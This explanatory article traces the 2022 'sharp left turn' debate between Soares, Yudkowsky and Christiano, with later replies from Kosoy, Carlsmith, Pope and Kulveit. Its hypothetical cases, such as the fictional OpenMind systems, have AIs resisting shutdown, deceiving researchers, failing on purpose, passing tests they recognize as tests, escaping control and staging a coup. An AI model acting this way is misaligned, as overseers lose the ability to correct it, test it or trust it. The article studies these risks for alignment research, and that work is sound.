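# Christiano's incremental-development objection to the sharp left turn

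## The sharp left turn and the 2022 exchange

The sharp left turn is a predicted event in the development of artificial intelligence. Nate Soares, who named it in June 2022, expects that at some point an AI's abilities will start to work well far outside the conditions of its training. He thinks whatever had kept the AI doing what its developers wanted will fail at the same time. Paul Christiano argued that month that developers need not face such a jump, because they can shape training deliberately and continue it as their systems grow more capable. Both men think advanced AI could permanently disempower humanity, but they disagree about how the danger would arrive, and so about how much people can learn from weaker systems beforehand.

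Soares was then executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California. His colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky had founded it in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, according to the history *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*. Christiano headed the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit he had founded in 2021.

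### Basic concepts

An AI is aligned if it pursues what its developers intend. In *The alignment problem from a deep learning perspective* (2022), Richard Ngo calls an AI's goals misaligned when they are very undesirable to humans. Concern about misalignment is mainly about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system at least roughly as competent as people at most intellectual work.

Developers train a modern AI rather than writing out its behaviour by hand. They start with a neural network, which is a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters, give it examples or tasks, and measure its error with a formula called the loss. Gradient descent then moves every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and the cycle repeats many times. Each step replaces the parameters θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where L is the loss, ∇L is its slope with respect to each parameter, and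 η is a small number that sets the step size. The usual version, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), estimates the slope from a small random batch of examples.

The loss measures only what the network does during training. Generalization is how the learned behaviour carries over to other situations, and a distribution shift is a difference between the training situations and the later ones. For example, a speech recognizer trained on studio recordings meets a distribution shift in a noisy kitchen, and its score on the recordings isn't enough to tell whether it will work there.

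Inclusive genetic fitness, a term from biology, is an organism's success in passing on its genes, including the copies its relatives carry. A worker bee that never breeds can still do well by this measure if she helps raise her sisters. In the arguments below, natural selection stands in for the training process, and inclusive genetic fitness stands in for what training rewards.

### The order of the texts

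Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a numbered list of reasons to expect that AGI will kill everyone, came out on the forum LessWrong on 5 June. Soares introduced the sharp left turn in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), which the forum's index page on the subject, *Sharp Left Turn*, dates to 15 June. Christiano published his reply, *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), on 19 June. MIRI didn't post Soares's piece on its own site until July, so the date of that copy wrongly suggests that it came after Christiano's reply.

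Christiano wrote four days after Soares, but he was answering Yudkowsky. He presents his post as a partial response to *AGI Ruin*, argues with "Eliezer" throughout, and never uses the phrase "sharp left turn". MIRI's *July 2022 Newsletter*, by Rob Bensinger (2022), also lists the post as a take on *AGI Ruin*. Christiano answered Soares directly in July, in a comment on Soares's next post, *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (12 July 2022).

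Christiano's June objection still bears on Soares, because Soares and Yudkowsky share the premise that Christiano attacks. Steven Byrnes (2025), in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, describes Soares's post as an elaboration of something already in Yudkowsky's list.

### Yudkowsky's claim about capabilities and alignment

Yudkowsky starts by arguing that developers cannot teach a very powerful AI not to kill its operators by letting it kill them and then marking the result as an error. They have to train it under conditions where failure does no lasting harm, and hope that the lesson holds where failure would be fatal. MIRI's copy of *AGI Ruin* calls the first use of an AI at a dangerous level of intelligence the "first critical try". Yudkowsky allows that developers can gather plenty of information from weaker systems before then, but a bad enough error on that try would leave nobody to learn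 from it. He sets a low standard for success and would accept an AGI that carried out some enormous, useful piece of engineering with less than an even chance of killing a billion people.

On this account, a rise in intelligence is itself a distribution shift. A more intelligent system has options that the weaker one lacked, and probably new ways of thinking, so faults can appear that nobody had a chance to correct. Yudkowsky also expects capability to rise fast, which would make many safeguards fail at about the same time.

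Yudkowsky argues that an AI's abilities should survive the shift when its alignment does not because the two receive different feedback. A system with a false belief makes wrong predictions, which raise the loss, and gradient descent corrects the mechanism that produced them in a way that fits with everything else the system has learned about prediction. Goals get no comparable correction. If two networks pursue different goals but act identically on every training example, their losses are equal, so gradient descent does not favor either one, however differently they would act elsewhere. Yudkowsky adds that general intelligence has a fairly simple core, which explains why natural selection could find it, and that alignment has no such core. He concludes that "capabilities generalize further than alignment once capabilities start to generalize far."

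The case of the two networks shows only that good behaviour in training does not determine what goal a network has, as Christiano grants in his reply. For the stronger conclusion that training will usually produce a bad goal, Yudkowsky relies on the single case of human evolution and on what he calls deep theoretical reasons.

### Soares's argument

Soares turned the general claim into a forecast about a particular moment. He cut the text from a longer draft and posted it with Bensinger's help, because he thought it was better than nothing.

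He guesses that some team will eventually have an AI that generalizes to physics, bioengineering and psychology well enough to threaten the whole world more or less alone. The AI would not need training for each feat. Humans reached the Moon using a general skill at thinking that they had acquired for other purposes, without generations of selection in which the worst rocket engineers died off.

Some people reply to Soares that a larger body, such as a government, would by then have a slightly weaker AI and could keep the stronger one in check. Soares answers with the human case again. Animal capabilities rose sharply when humans appeared, and with machines, people now far outdo every other species in airspeed, altitude and cargo weight. He acknowledges the usual rejoinders, such as that natural selection was a clumsy optimizer or that the jump came from culture, which cannot be invented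 twice, but he does not answer them. He says he is summarizing his position at this point rather than arguing for it, so the post's case for a sudden jump rests on one historical example.

His next step concerns what happens to alignment during the jump, and here he uses the ape analogy. Natural selection favoured apes that passed on their genes. The apes ate because they were hungry and mated because it felt good, and in their surroundings those drives served fitness well. They could not have reasoned about genes. Their human descendants can, and yet they did not begin to eat and have sex for the sake of their genes. They invented condoms, and they would resist anyone who tried to take away their pleasure in food. Soares points out that clever people are eager to make their beliefs more accurate but have no similar wish to swap their appetites for calculations of fitness. The drives had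 matched the target only while their owners lacked other options. He expects the habits that training instils in an AI to go the same way. (Whether evolution is a fair model of AI training is a dispute of its own.)

Soares uses the image of a well to explain why capabilities should generalize when alignment does not. He argues that many kinds of training teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully, and that a simple logical structure underlies those lessons, much as the laws of arithmetic underlie every sum people do with apples. A system that improves at almost anything therefore slides towards the same general competence, at the bottom of the "capabilities well". The shape of the well does not fix the objective that this competence serves, which Soares calls a free parameter. A system at the bottom can have almost any objective, and nothing of similar strength draws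 it towards the one its developers want.

A commenter under Soares's post objected that doing good science and pursuing goals single-mindedly, which would include avoiding shutdown, may have separate logical structures, and asked why an AI should not learn the first well before the second. The commenter compared Soares's reasoning to a prediction, made before the industrial revolution, that people who learned to harness vast amounts of energy would soon be making vast amounts of matter, since the two are fundamentally the same. Energy and matter are the same, but the rate of exchange makes the conversion impractical. An AI with superhuman scientific ability and no strong drive of its own could help with alignment before the dangerous kind of AI existed.

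Soares needs the two structures to arrive at roughly the same time because he goes on to argue that competence damages earlier safety training. A system can reach almost any goal more easily if it keeps running, so a capable planner has a reason to avoid shutdown whatever its goal. Researchers call such a reason an instrumental incentive. This one works against corrigibility, which is an AI's willingness to accept correction and shutdown. Soares expects the incentive to override a trained reflex to permit shutdown, just as people's old mistakes in arithmetic disappeared once they understood arithmetic. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky compares this to teaching a system that already understands addition that 222 plus 222 is 555 as a special case. The lesson might hold for the sums used in training, but it would probably fail on new ones.

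### The OpenMind story

Soares combines the steps in a story about a fictional developer called OpenMind. Its researchers train AI systems in many video games and simulated worlds, and the systems learn to pursue objectives described in plain English. The researchers also train the systems to let characters marked as operators remove them from a game. In Minecraft, the systems are trained not to strip-mine the landscape, as practice in leaving their surroundings alone. They learn the right answers to moral dilemmas as easily as the answers to any other questions. The researchers decide that alignment was easy and that they got lucky.

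Then one of the systems goes through the sharp left turn. The researchers had trained it not to persuade itself that bad situations were unlikely, and that training carries over to the new conditions, but its training to permit shutdown fails. The AI now wants to keep running, and to deceive the researchers where that is useful. Both kinds of training had seemed equally reliable before the turn. On Soares's account, the training against self-persuasion lasted because it made the system's picture of the world more accurate, which the capabilities well reinforces, while the willingness to shut down had no such support.

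The story also explains why good test results do not reassure him. He notes that chimps learn from human cues more easily than squirrels do, but he sees no reason to think that a chimp with an enhanced mind would be more likely than an enhanced squirrel to give up hunger and eat purely for the sake of its genes. He expects AI systems to keep improving on measures of alignment right up to the turn. In a footnote, he admits that this makes the thesis awkward to test and names a few things that could change his mind.

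Soares says the sharp left turn could happen through recursive self-improvement, in which an AI rewrites itself into a more intelligent AI that then does the same. He says he isn't relying on this, although readers often assume that it is what he means by the sharp left turn. Humans left the other animals far behind without understanding or controlling their own minds well enough to improve themselves this way. Soares compares solving alignment to mastering any other scientific field, and doesn't think it is exceptionally hard technically. He is pessimistic mostly because he believes almost nobody is working on the central difficulty.

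### Three claims in one prediction

In August 2022 four researchers at the AI laboratory DeepMind set out to make the prediction more concrete. Victoria Krakovna, Vikrant Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Refining the Sharp Left Turn threat model, part 1*, divided it into three claims:

1. An AI's capabilities will generalize far, into many fields that its training did not cover. Two optional additions make the claim more alarming: the capabilities may all generalize at once, and they may do so in an abrupt transition.
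2. Alignment techniques that worked before the transition will fail during it, because the new abilities come from something the techniques were not built for.
3. People will be unable to step in, either because they do not notice in time or because they notice and cannot fix the problem fast enough.

Krakovna and colleagues also proposed mechanisms, which Soares's June post mostly lacks. Capabilities could outpace training if the AI did much of its learning outside gradient descent, for example by writing notes to itself and building on them. Soares had suggested something similar in July, pointing out that the explosion of human technical knowledge happened through culture, while genes stayed largely the same. An abrupt transition could occur if many skills had been improving steadily while one missing piece held them all back. That piece might be the AI's understanding that it is an AI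 and of how its training and deployment work. With that understanding, it could use all its other skills to plan around its training and deployment.

Christiano's point that training is continuous and deliberate counts most directly against an abrupt transition and against the second claim, that older techniques will fail. It counts less against the claim that capabilities will generalize far. One of the DeepMind authors later described the sharp left turn as a special case of a broader account of AI risk, which requires far-reaching capabilities and a human failure to intervene, but not the abrupt jump or the strong form of the second claim. Even if Soares were refuted, then, a good deal of danger would remain. Christiano would not dispute this, since in the same June post he says there is a good chance that an AI catastrophe would look like a sudden coup.

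## The argument about training: can alignment keep pace?

Christiano never set out his objection as a single argument. It is scattered through the long list of disagreements in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, most of which, by his own account, he states without argument. Five of the entries together make a case against the sharp left turn:

1. No foreseeable way of building AI needs alignment to survive one drastic shift from low to high intelligence, because developers can keep training as intelligence gradually rises. This attacks the claim that older alignment techniques will fail during the transition.
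2. Before any AI can do something as impressive as designing molecular machines, other systems will have done something slightly less impressive, because training selects for visibly good performance. If so, the transition should not be abrupt, and people should notice it coming.
3. AI systems will improve themselves by doing research much as people do, and they will get better at it gradually. This also counts against an abrupt transition.
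4. AI systems will help with alignment research before they become catastrophically dangerous. Christiano is disputing here that people will be unable to fix problems fast enough.
5. Researchers can learn a lot about alignment from experiments and failures before the first critical try, so they need not go into the transition with untested techniques.

None of the five denies that capabilities will generalize far beyond training.

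The claim about visible performance is an answer to Yudkowsky, who often pictures an AI that hides its abilities until it has a chance to act. Christiano replies that a network that holds back on its training tasks scores worse, so gradient descent will change it into one that doesn't. Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment theorist whose work MIRI has supported, reviewed Christiano's post in December 2023 and found a gap in this reply. Developers may train an AI in a field with plenty of data and then use it in one with very little. Gradient descent puts hardly any pressure on its performance where data is scarce, so the AI could fail there on purpose.

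Kosoy points out that it could be much easier to write down a formal objective, and so to produce training data, for capabilities research than for alignment research. Christiano expects that by the time AI can double the pace of AI research, it can also greatly speed up alignment work. He adds that checking a proposal is usually much easier than coming up with one, and Kosoy agrees on this point. But Christiano's premise depends on AI helping both kinds of research roughly equally, and he gives no specific reason to expect that.

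Kosoy's objection about self-improvement combines two of Christiano's earlier ideas. Christiano had modelled AI progress with the equation dx/dt = x², where x is capability. Its solution, x = 1/(T − t), rises smoothly but becomes infinite at time T. He had also argued that a new method usually starts out worse than the old one, so capability doesn't jump when the new method overtakes it. Kosoy argues that AI designed specially for self-improvement might follow its own, steeper curve, which at some point crosses the curve of ordinary progress.

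Suppose growth obeys dx/dt = ax², so the time left before the curve becomes infinite is 1/(ax), and suppose the new method's value of a is ten times as large as the old method's. When the new method overtakes the old one, x is the same on both curves, but the remaining time is one-tenth as long on the new curve. Gradual improvement could therefore come with very little warning. Christiano's premise leaves this possibility open, but Kosoy bases her expectation of an early crossing on theoretical models, not on any observed system, so the possibility is not yet a reason to think the premise false.

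### What Christiano concedes

Christiano expects fast progress and does not claim that it will be safe. He expects AI to go from having a large impact on the world to transforming it unrecognizably in years rather than decades, and he sees a real chance that this will take only months. He expects no strong technical obstacle around the human level, and thinks AI could go from doing a tiny share of the world's intellectual work to doing most of it within a few years.

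He also grants that good behaviour in training does not reveal an AI's motives. Above some level of capability, an AI with almost any goal has a reason to score well, because a low loss helps it keep its influence over the world. His argument that gradient descent forces an AI to show its abilities on the training tasks therefore does not extend to its motives. He can expect gradual progress and still take an abrupt coup seriously, because systems could gain influence step by step and behave well until a coup could succeed.

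Christiano also does not expect commercial pressure to solve the problem, because companies can probably build valuable products without solving alignment and so may not have to face it until it is too late. He says that no current plan is very likely to work without a lot of revision. In a comment under his post, he put the chance of humanity losing control of its future to misaligned AI at about 20%, and the chance of extinction slightly lower. In the same discussion, Yudkowsky asked why another researcher had kept a list of objections to *AGI Ruin* private, and worried that people were holding back for fear of a hostile reception.

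### One large jump or many small steps

Suppose OpenMind, Soares's fictional developer, trains its game-playing systems to accept shutdown, does no further alignment training, and then makes one enormous jump in capability. Soares and Christiano would both expect trouble. Christiano agrees that if people received an extraordinarily powerful AI and failed to align it, disaster could unfold as fast as it does in Yudkowsky's stories, but he thinks AI is very unlikely to arrive that way.

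Now suppose OpenMind makes the same gain in a hundred small steps. After each step, the researchers retrain the system to accept shutdown in harder situations and test whether it does. Version 40 begins to stall when an operator tries to remove it from a game. It is too weak to do harm, so the researchers can look for the cause, change the training and see whether version 41 still stalls. Version 100 then faces situations only slightly different from the ones in which they trained version 99.

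Christiano concedes that this can still go wrong. Version 70 might learn to comply because it has worked out that the researchers are watching, and every later test would then look reassuring. Christiano thinks researchers can study this kind of deception in advance, and that solving it would let them see and study the remaining problems. If they fail, he says, everyone dies. Repeating the process carefully helps OpenMind only if its tests can detect an AI that is trying to pass them.

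Soares expects the hundred steps to fail even if the first ninety-nine versions pass honestly. A step that the researchers planned as a small one might give the system the ability to learn and reorganize its thinking by itself, and most of its growth would then happen before the next round of training. Yudkowsky's argument about the "first critical try" adds a difficulty that does not depend on the size of the step. If version 83 could not have escaped from OpenMind's control and version 84 can, then version 84 is the first that can actually choose whether to escape, even if the two versions differ very little.

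Christiano hopes that gradient descent can select for AI systems that raise strong objections to one another's proposals. Kosoy replies that such a system might do this properly almost every time and then, at a critical moment, persuade a person to release a dangerous AI. Even if gradient descent corrected the fault immediately afterwards, it would be too late.

Anthropic's essay *Putting up Bumpers* (2025) proposes something close to the stepwise approach for early AGI. Developers would give top priority to building and testing safeguards that let them change course if they discover they have built, or even released, a misaligned model. The essay's premise is that people can catch and fix misalignment even if they cannot solve alignment in general. Soares denies that this will hold when it matters most.

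Yudkowsky rejected the incremental approach in a comment on Kosoy's review. He wrote that nobody can solve the problem by adjusting systems weak enough to be safe and hoping their behaviour carries over to dangerous levels. He also disputed Kosoy's description of him as someone who prefers to solve problems on paper first. He doesn't think paper solutions will work either, and he wants humanity to stop and find ways to make people more intelligent before it continues.

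### Gains from outside gradient descent

The incremental approach assumes that training covers most of what the AI gains. Soares attacked this assumption in July 2022, in his survey of other researchers' plans. One plan he criticized was ARC's project on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), in which developers train a second network, the reporter, to say truthfully what the main AI knows. If the AI began to think about deceiving its developers, the reporter would reveal it and gradient descent could correct it. Soares argued against an imaginary defender of the plan because Christiano had been on holiday when Soares last tried to understand it.

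Soares's first objection is that an AI might gain its newest abilities outside gradient descent, as humans gained theirs through culture, and that developers might then have no easy way to correct its behaviour with gradients. He gave the same reply to the suggestion that each training step could make a system slightly more capable and slightly better aligned, given a good enough measure of what people value. He thinks an intelligence can gain a lot of skill, but no alignment, between steps by building on what it already knows.

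The other objection is that an AI could develop concepts that its reporter can't interpret. Soares imagines scientists scanning the brains of mammals throughout their evolution. They decode the visual system and keep up well as far as the primates, but their tools suddenly become inadequate when one species invents language and abstract mathematics. A reporter that did keep up with an AI would have to be extremely capable itself, and developers would need some way to keep it honest through its own sharp left turn.

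Soares did not conclude that work on weaker systems is useless. Rob Bensinger, answering questions under Soares's post that September, said a perfect understanding of how current systems reasoned would be worth having. He expected there to be little time to solve the harder problem once it arrived, because other developers would soon build the same technology and one of them might destroy the world by accident.

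Christiano replied in a long comment. He said that he often thought about abilities arising outside gradient descent, and gave four examples:

- The AI might run a search inside itself, for instance for hypotheses that fit its data. Christiano thinks aligning this search resembles aligning gradient descent. The difference is that developers cannot reach the inner search directly, so training has to reward the AI for aligning it, and an aligned search has to be nearly as easy to learn as a misaligned one.
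- Patterns of thought might compete inside the AI, and those that gain influence might take over without anyone having chosen them. He finds this trickier, because the training process has less control over it. One remedy would be a deliberate search strong enough to beat the accidental one, which he calls tough but not obviously impossible.
- The AI might reason about how to think better. In that case he hopes that an aligned AI would try to think in aligned ways. If humans had cared about spreading their DNA, he says, they would have steered their culture towards it.
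- The AI might invent new algorithms that carry dangers of their own. It could want to stay aligned and still fail, just as people who want humanity to flourish may build an AI that wants paperclips. Christiano accepts that this is a real problem, but expects an aligned AI to be working on it too.

He regards none of the four as decisive. His answers on reasoning and new algorithms work like a mathematical induction: if the AI is aligned at one stage, it will help to keep itself aligned at the next. He treats the reporter similarly, asking how to find a good one after a single step of gradient descent, given a good one before it. An induction fails if any step fails, and Soares predicts that one will. Christiano replies that Soares has not described that step, and that he has shown gains could come from elsewhere but not why methods designed to follow those gains would fail.

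Christiano also finds the image of a "capabilities well" too vague to help until Soares says what the well looks like inside an AI, how the resulting problems differ from those of gradient descent, and why particular methods would not generalize. ARC's researchers write down specific ways in which an AI's abilities might generalize far beyond training, such as through an accurate model of causes or continued trial and error after release, and then check whether an alignment method would generalize too. Christiano had spent a long time around MIRI and thought he probably understood its view better than almost anyone outside it, but he still couldn't tell what Soares had in mind.

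John Wentworth, whose research Soares had singled out in the same post as tackling the real problem, objected to this demand. He said, in a summary he admitted was uncharitable, that Christiano was assuming that stating the problem faithfully and concretely was not itself the hard part. Researchers often sense the same obstacle in many failed plans before they can define it, and Wentworth thought they should work on defining it instead of setting it aside. He compared Christiano to someone who says that nobody can have any idea whether an updated COVID vaccine works until a full clinical trial is complete.

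Christiano answered that by "concrete" he meant examples of the difficulty and of how it defeats a particular plan, not a formal statement. He would accept a loosely defined obstacle if people had found it by watching plans fail. But existing alignment plans fail for more basic reasons, and he knew of none that had overcome those and then run into the sharp left turn. Wentworth is right that a problem can be real before anyone can state it well. Soares, however, uses the sharp left turn to dismiss many specific research plans, which requires more detail than he gave.

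### The first critical try

Christiano accuses Yudkowsky of conflating two claims. Christiano accepts that people must get alignment right on the first critical try, but rejects the claim that they can learn nothing about alignment from experiments and failures before it. The accusation is not quite fair to *AGI Ruin*, where Yudkowsky allows that weaker systems will provide plenty of information. The two men actually disagree about how much of that information will still apply to stronger ones.

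Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, separates these questions in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (2024). A person who drinks from a new bottle of water makes a critical try, since poison would leave no chance to learn, but nobody worries because poison is so unlikely. The Moon landing was difficult but worked the first time because engineers had learned enough from similar, safer situations. Having to succeed on the first try is frightening only if failure is fairly likely and no safer situation is similar enough to learn from.

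In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky uses the history of neural networks to explain why he expects alignment to fail. For decades, researchers built these networks with sigmoids, complicated functions that pass training signals badly through many layers. They eventually found and adopted a far simpler function that works much better, which returns the larger of its input and zero. Yudkowsky expects developers to make the first critical try with the alignment equivalent of sigmoids. He does not think the problem impossible for people who have a century and unlimited retries. Developing AI in small steps allows some of those retries, but only on systems that aren't yet dangerous.

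Carlsmith defines the first critical try as the first time that AI could disempower humanity if it tried. A single AI might be able to do this, or several might, either by working together or by seeking power at around the same time without any agreement. He thinks people could prevent a single AI from reaching this point by keeping the rest of the world strong enough to resist any one system. But they would probably need other AI systems to do so, and those systems could collectively become strong enough to take over. Christiano relies on a similar balance when he says that other powerful AI will exist before any system can overwhelm humans with advanced technology. Gradual development could therefore prevent a critical try with a single AI without preventing one with many.

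Yudkowsky and Soares returned to the argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. As Carlsmith describes it, they argue that present methods give AI systems a tangle of strange drives that happen to produce good behaviour in training but would lead to catastrophe in a much more powerful system. They answer the objection that current AI behaves oddly only in extreme cases by repeating the distribution shift argument from *AGI Ruin*. A superintelligent AI, they say, would constantly be in situations unlike its training, simply because it would be more intelligent and have more options.

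Carlsmith, who was about to join Anthropic when he wrote his reply, thinks developers might avoid most of that shift. They could raise an AI's capability only in settings where it has no opportunity to escape or seize power, before or after the increase. Then they could hold its capability fixed and test it thoroughly before giving it more important work. The AI that met a dangerous opportunity would be no more intelligent than the one they had tested. Where developers could not arrange this, he suggests making the capability increase that first creates such an opportunity as small as possible. This makes Christiano's objection more specific, because it separates a rise in intelligence from a rise in what the AI is free to do. The plan is demanding because developers would have to know what a more capable system could do before they built it.

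Carlsmith also questions how good the alignment has to be. An AI that optimizes the whole future might need almost exactly the right values, but an AI that follows instructions mainly has to refuse certain actions. He compares this to recognizing cats in photographs, where image classifiers make some mistakes no human would make but still work well enough on most new pictures. He thinks Yudkowsky and Soares show that an AI's motives will generalize imperfectly, but do too little to show that the imperfections will include a bid for power in the situations that actually arise.

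Carlsmith acknowledges that the comparison is limited because an image classifier doesn't try to mislead anyone about how it will treat the next picture. He is very worried that an advanced AI might, and he calls it extremely dangerous to rely on superhuman systems with alien motives. Even if developers increase an AI's capability in a safe setting, the increase itself could lead the AI to start deceiving them. It could then pass every test at its new, fixed level of capability because it recognized them as tests.

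## What human evolution and animal breeding show

Soares's one historical example of a sudden jump is the arrival of humans. He argues that their arrival abruptly changed the trends in airspeed, altitude and cargo weight. If natural selection, a continuous process, could produce such an abrupt change, continuous training might too.

Human progress sped up late, though. A reader's comment on Jan Kulveit's *We don’t understand what happened with culture enough* (2023) dates the first *Homo sapiens* to about 300,000 years ago, the first farming to about 12,000 years ago and the first writing to about 6,000 years ago. Aircraft are only a few centuries old. For most of that time, people with much the same brains lived as hunter-gatherers. This fits Soares's example of the Moon landing. But the curves mostly show how fast knowledge accumulated once it could, so the comparison with AI depends on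 what started that accumulation and whether AI development has anything like it.

### What natural selection favoured

Christiano addressed the human example in *Takeoff speeds* (2018), four years before Soares used it. He argued that AI would probably transform the world through continuous acceleration rather than one small group's breakthrough. He called this a slow takeoff and defined it as one in which world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even a slow takeoff would be very fast, since doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year.

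Humans look like a counterexample, because they became vastly more capable within a few million years of separating from chimpanzees. Christiano's explanation is that natural selection was hardly favouring the abilities that made the difference. A chimp's reproductive success depends very little on designing tools, doing science or passing on knowledge, so simple changes that would have made chimps much better at these things could go unmade for a very long time. Natural selection also doesn't favour skills because distant descendants will need them. And it acts mainly on individuals, who gain little from teaching the next generation, although the group gains a lot.

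Christiano concludes that the quantity under selection changes smoothly, while other quantities can jump. Developers select for usefulness, so usefulness should rise smoothly. This is a good reason to discount the human case, but he doesn't treat it as proof. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an account of the dispute on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that he still put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

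In a point-by-point commentary on Christiano's essay in September 2021, Yudkowsky argued that chimps cannot build a nuclear plant because they are not general enough, since the job requires physics, chemistry and metallurgy all at once. Natural selection shaped human brains for chipping handaxes, carrying water and outwitting other humans, yet the same brains later built nuclear plants. Because natural selection adds only a few genes at a time, he argued, a small change to a chimp-like design must be able to add a huge range of abilities. AI developers might find a similar change.

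He also denied that a slightly worse design has only a slightly smaller effect. Chimps have at least 95% of the human brain's design, by his estimate, but far less than 10% of the human effect on the world. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their first successful aircraft, but those prototypes did not fly at a fifth of its speed. He accused Christiano of arguing from ignorance by reasoning that evolution was different, so the human case doesn't apply, and progress will therefore be smooth by default.

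Yudkowsky is right that smoothness needs its own evidence. But even if a small change with enormous effects exists, developers could build few or many useful but less general systems before they find it. He conceded part of this. He expected the curve to look somewhat different when people aim for generality, and he thought gradient descent on large language models was following a path somewhat closer to Christiano's.

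### Would developers overlook something simple?

In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Richard Ngo split Christiano's argument into two claims and gave each a rough probability. He put 50% on the claim that simple changes would make chimps or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and 30% on the claim that people will continually pursue every simple, powerful change to their AI systems.

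His doubts about the first claim come partly from research on how skills spread. If each learner copies a skill correctly with probability *p*, a chain of teachers and learners lasts 1/(1 − *p*) generations on average. Raising *p* from 0.90 to 0.95 doubles this from 10 generations to 20. A small improvement in memory or social skill could therefore make culture much more useful, even if natural selection had favoured culture all along. If AI has thresholds of this kind, its usefulness could jump even if developers had been aiming at usefulness all along.

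On the second claim, Ngo points out that the field of AI dismissed neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*. He doubts that anyone who had never seen cultural learning would have predicted how much it could help chimps. A late discovery might also have a larger effect in AI than elsewhere, because the computing power available to exploit it keeps growing.

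A comment under Ngo's post replies that what an optimizer selects for matters more than how skilled it is. Natural selection could favour only immediate reproductive success, and culture did little for that. Culture is useful, so people who want useful AI have a reason to look for it.

That reply works only if developers can train for usefulness directly, and Ngo expects that they often cannot. They may instead train on whatever is easy to measure and hope that broader abilities follow, as happened with GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which learned by predicting text. Those abilities would then be by-products of training, much as technology was a by-product of selection for fitness, and by Christiano's own reasoning, by-products can change abruptly. Christiano can answer that developers also choose between whole systems and keep the ones that prove useful. Ngo grants that the problem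 had not yet appeared across the field as a whole, but suspects that it will.

### Breeding as the better comparison

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (June 2022), Christiano calls natural selection a relatively weak analogy for machine learning, mainly because people can shape training deliberately, and he proposes animal breeding instead. He imagines a programme that breeds humans for friendliness and corrigibility. He thinks the resulting humans would quite likely be friendly and corrigible across the present range of human behaviour. If the smartest of these friendly humans kept running the programme carefully, he thinks it might plausibly break down only far beyond current human abilities.

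*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* revives the comparison with breeding in response to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book. Breeders control their animals' environment, just as developers choose the text a language model learns from, whereas no one has that control in natural selection.

The breeding analogy weakens Yudkowsky's argument from evolution. No one was trying to produce apes that cared about their genes, so the lack of such apes is poor evidence about what deliberate selection can achieve. The analogy gives much less support to the prediction that alignment will last. Christiano's breeding programme is imaginary, and he calls the conclusion tentative. Real breeders have changed the temperament of dogs and cattle, but they have never made an animal intelligent enough to gain options its owners had not foreseen, which is the situation Soares worries about.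 Breeders also select on behaviour, so a human who understood the programme could pretend to be friendly and would be chosen to have children.

Christiano's remaining claim is that failure would begin far above the human level, when friendly and very able minds would already be helping with the selection. In Soares's account, by contrast, the apes failed once they could think about genes at all.

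Soares concedes that people can foresee the difficulties and adjust their training, which gives them a better chance than natural selection had, but he says current proposals do not look hopeful to him. In a comment on his post, Ngo replied that any solution to alignment will exploit some difference between evolution and AI development. The human example alone therefore cannot show whether a plan exploits a real difference. Soares had also called human evolution the only real example of developing an intelligence, and Ngo asked whether raising a child should count as well.

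### Pope's explanation of the human jump

Christiano had argued that evolution selected for the wrong target. In April 2023, the AI researcher Quintin Pope made a stronger version of the case. His essay, *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, attributes the human jump to a specific cause and argues that AI development lacks it. The essay won first prize in a contest run by the foundation Open Philanthropy.

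In most species, Pope writes, animals learn throughout their lives and everything they have learned disappears when they die. Only genes reach the next generation. Humans found a way round this loss when they began to pass knowledge on through culture. He estimates the effect in three steps:

1. Suppose a brain makes two updates a second. Over a generation of 20 years, or about 631 million seconds, that comes to about 1.26 billion updates.
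2. Suppose only one part in 10,000 of what people learn enters the lasting stock of culture. That leaves the equivalent of about 126,000 updates per generation.
3. Genetic evolution makes one update per generation, so culture moves roughly 100,000 times faster.

The share of their learning that people pass on is a guess, but even at one part in ten million, culture would be more than 100 times faster than natural selection. The weaker assumption is that a brain update and a generation of natural selection carry comparable amounts of information. Pope thinks a brain update probably carries more.

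On this account, the human jump made use of an enormous amount of learning that evolution had been discarding. AI developers don't waste learning on that scale. They put most of their computing power into one large training run and use small models to plan it. OpenAI, for example, predicted some of GPT-4's abilities from models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less computing power. Developers usually train each new model from scratch, which discards earlier work. But if each model uses ten times as much computing power as the last, all the earlier models together used only about 11% as much as the newest one, so recovering their work would add little.

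Pope argues that a developer could repeat what happened to humans only by creating an inner learning process whose objective left out human values, giving it about a billion times as much optimization as the outer process, and letting it run without supervision. He considers this a terrible design even for someone who cares only about capabilities.

Pope accepts that a fast takeoff could happen if AI systems speed up AI research or collect their own new training data. He considers the second route riskier because an AI that repeatedly chooses its own data might drift away from human values. He expects either route to be less abrupt than the jump in human capabilities and thinks researchers can study both in existing systems.

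### Is that explanation right?

Kulveit rejects Pope's account of animals because they pass on much besides genes, through imitation, parental teaching, chemical signals and changes to their surroundings such as beaver dams. About a tenth of the neurons in two regions of the monkey brain respond both when the monkey acts and when it watches another perform the same action, which suggests that monkeys can pass on a lot through imitation. If animals already had so much capacity to pass on information, it is odd that evolution did not make use of it when the gain was so large.

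Kulveit suggests that ideas may first have begun to spread from brain to brain faster than people forgot them, starting a second evolutionary process that acted on culture. That process could then have led to the use of fire, trade and language. To show how abrupt this could be, he imagines a world in which an animal can cast a useful spell by repeating one exact string of 128 bits. Animals might have had ample capacity to copy the string for millions of years before one of them came across it.

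Jacob Cannell, who also writes on AI and evolution, objected in the comments that none of these animal channels can carry general knowledge about the world without symbolic language. Kulveit answered that symbolic language is the kind of invention that can arrive suddenly. Cannell's point supports much of Pope's claim that humans pass on far more than other animals, but it does not explain how the process began. Kulveit does not claim to know what happened either, and he is wary of strong conclusions about AI drawn from it.

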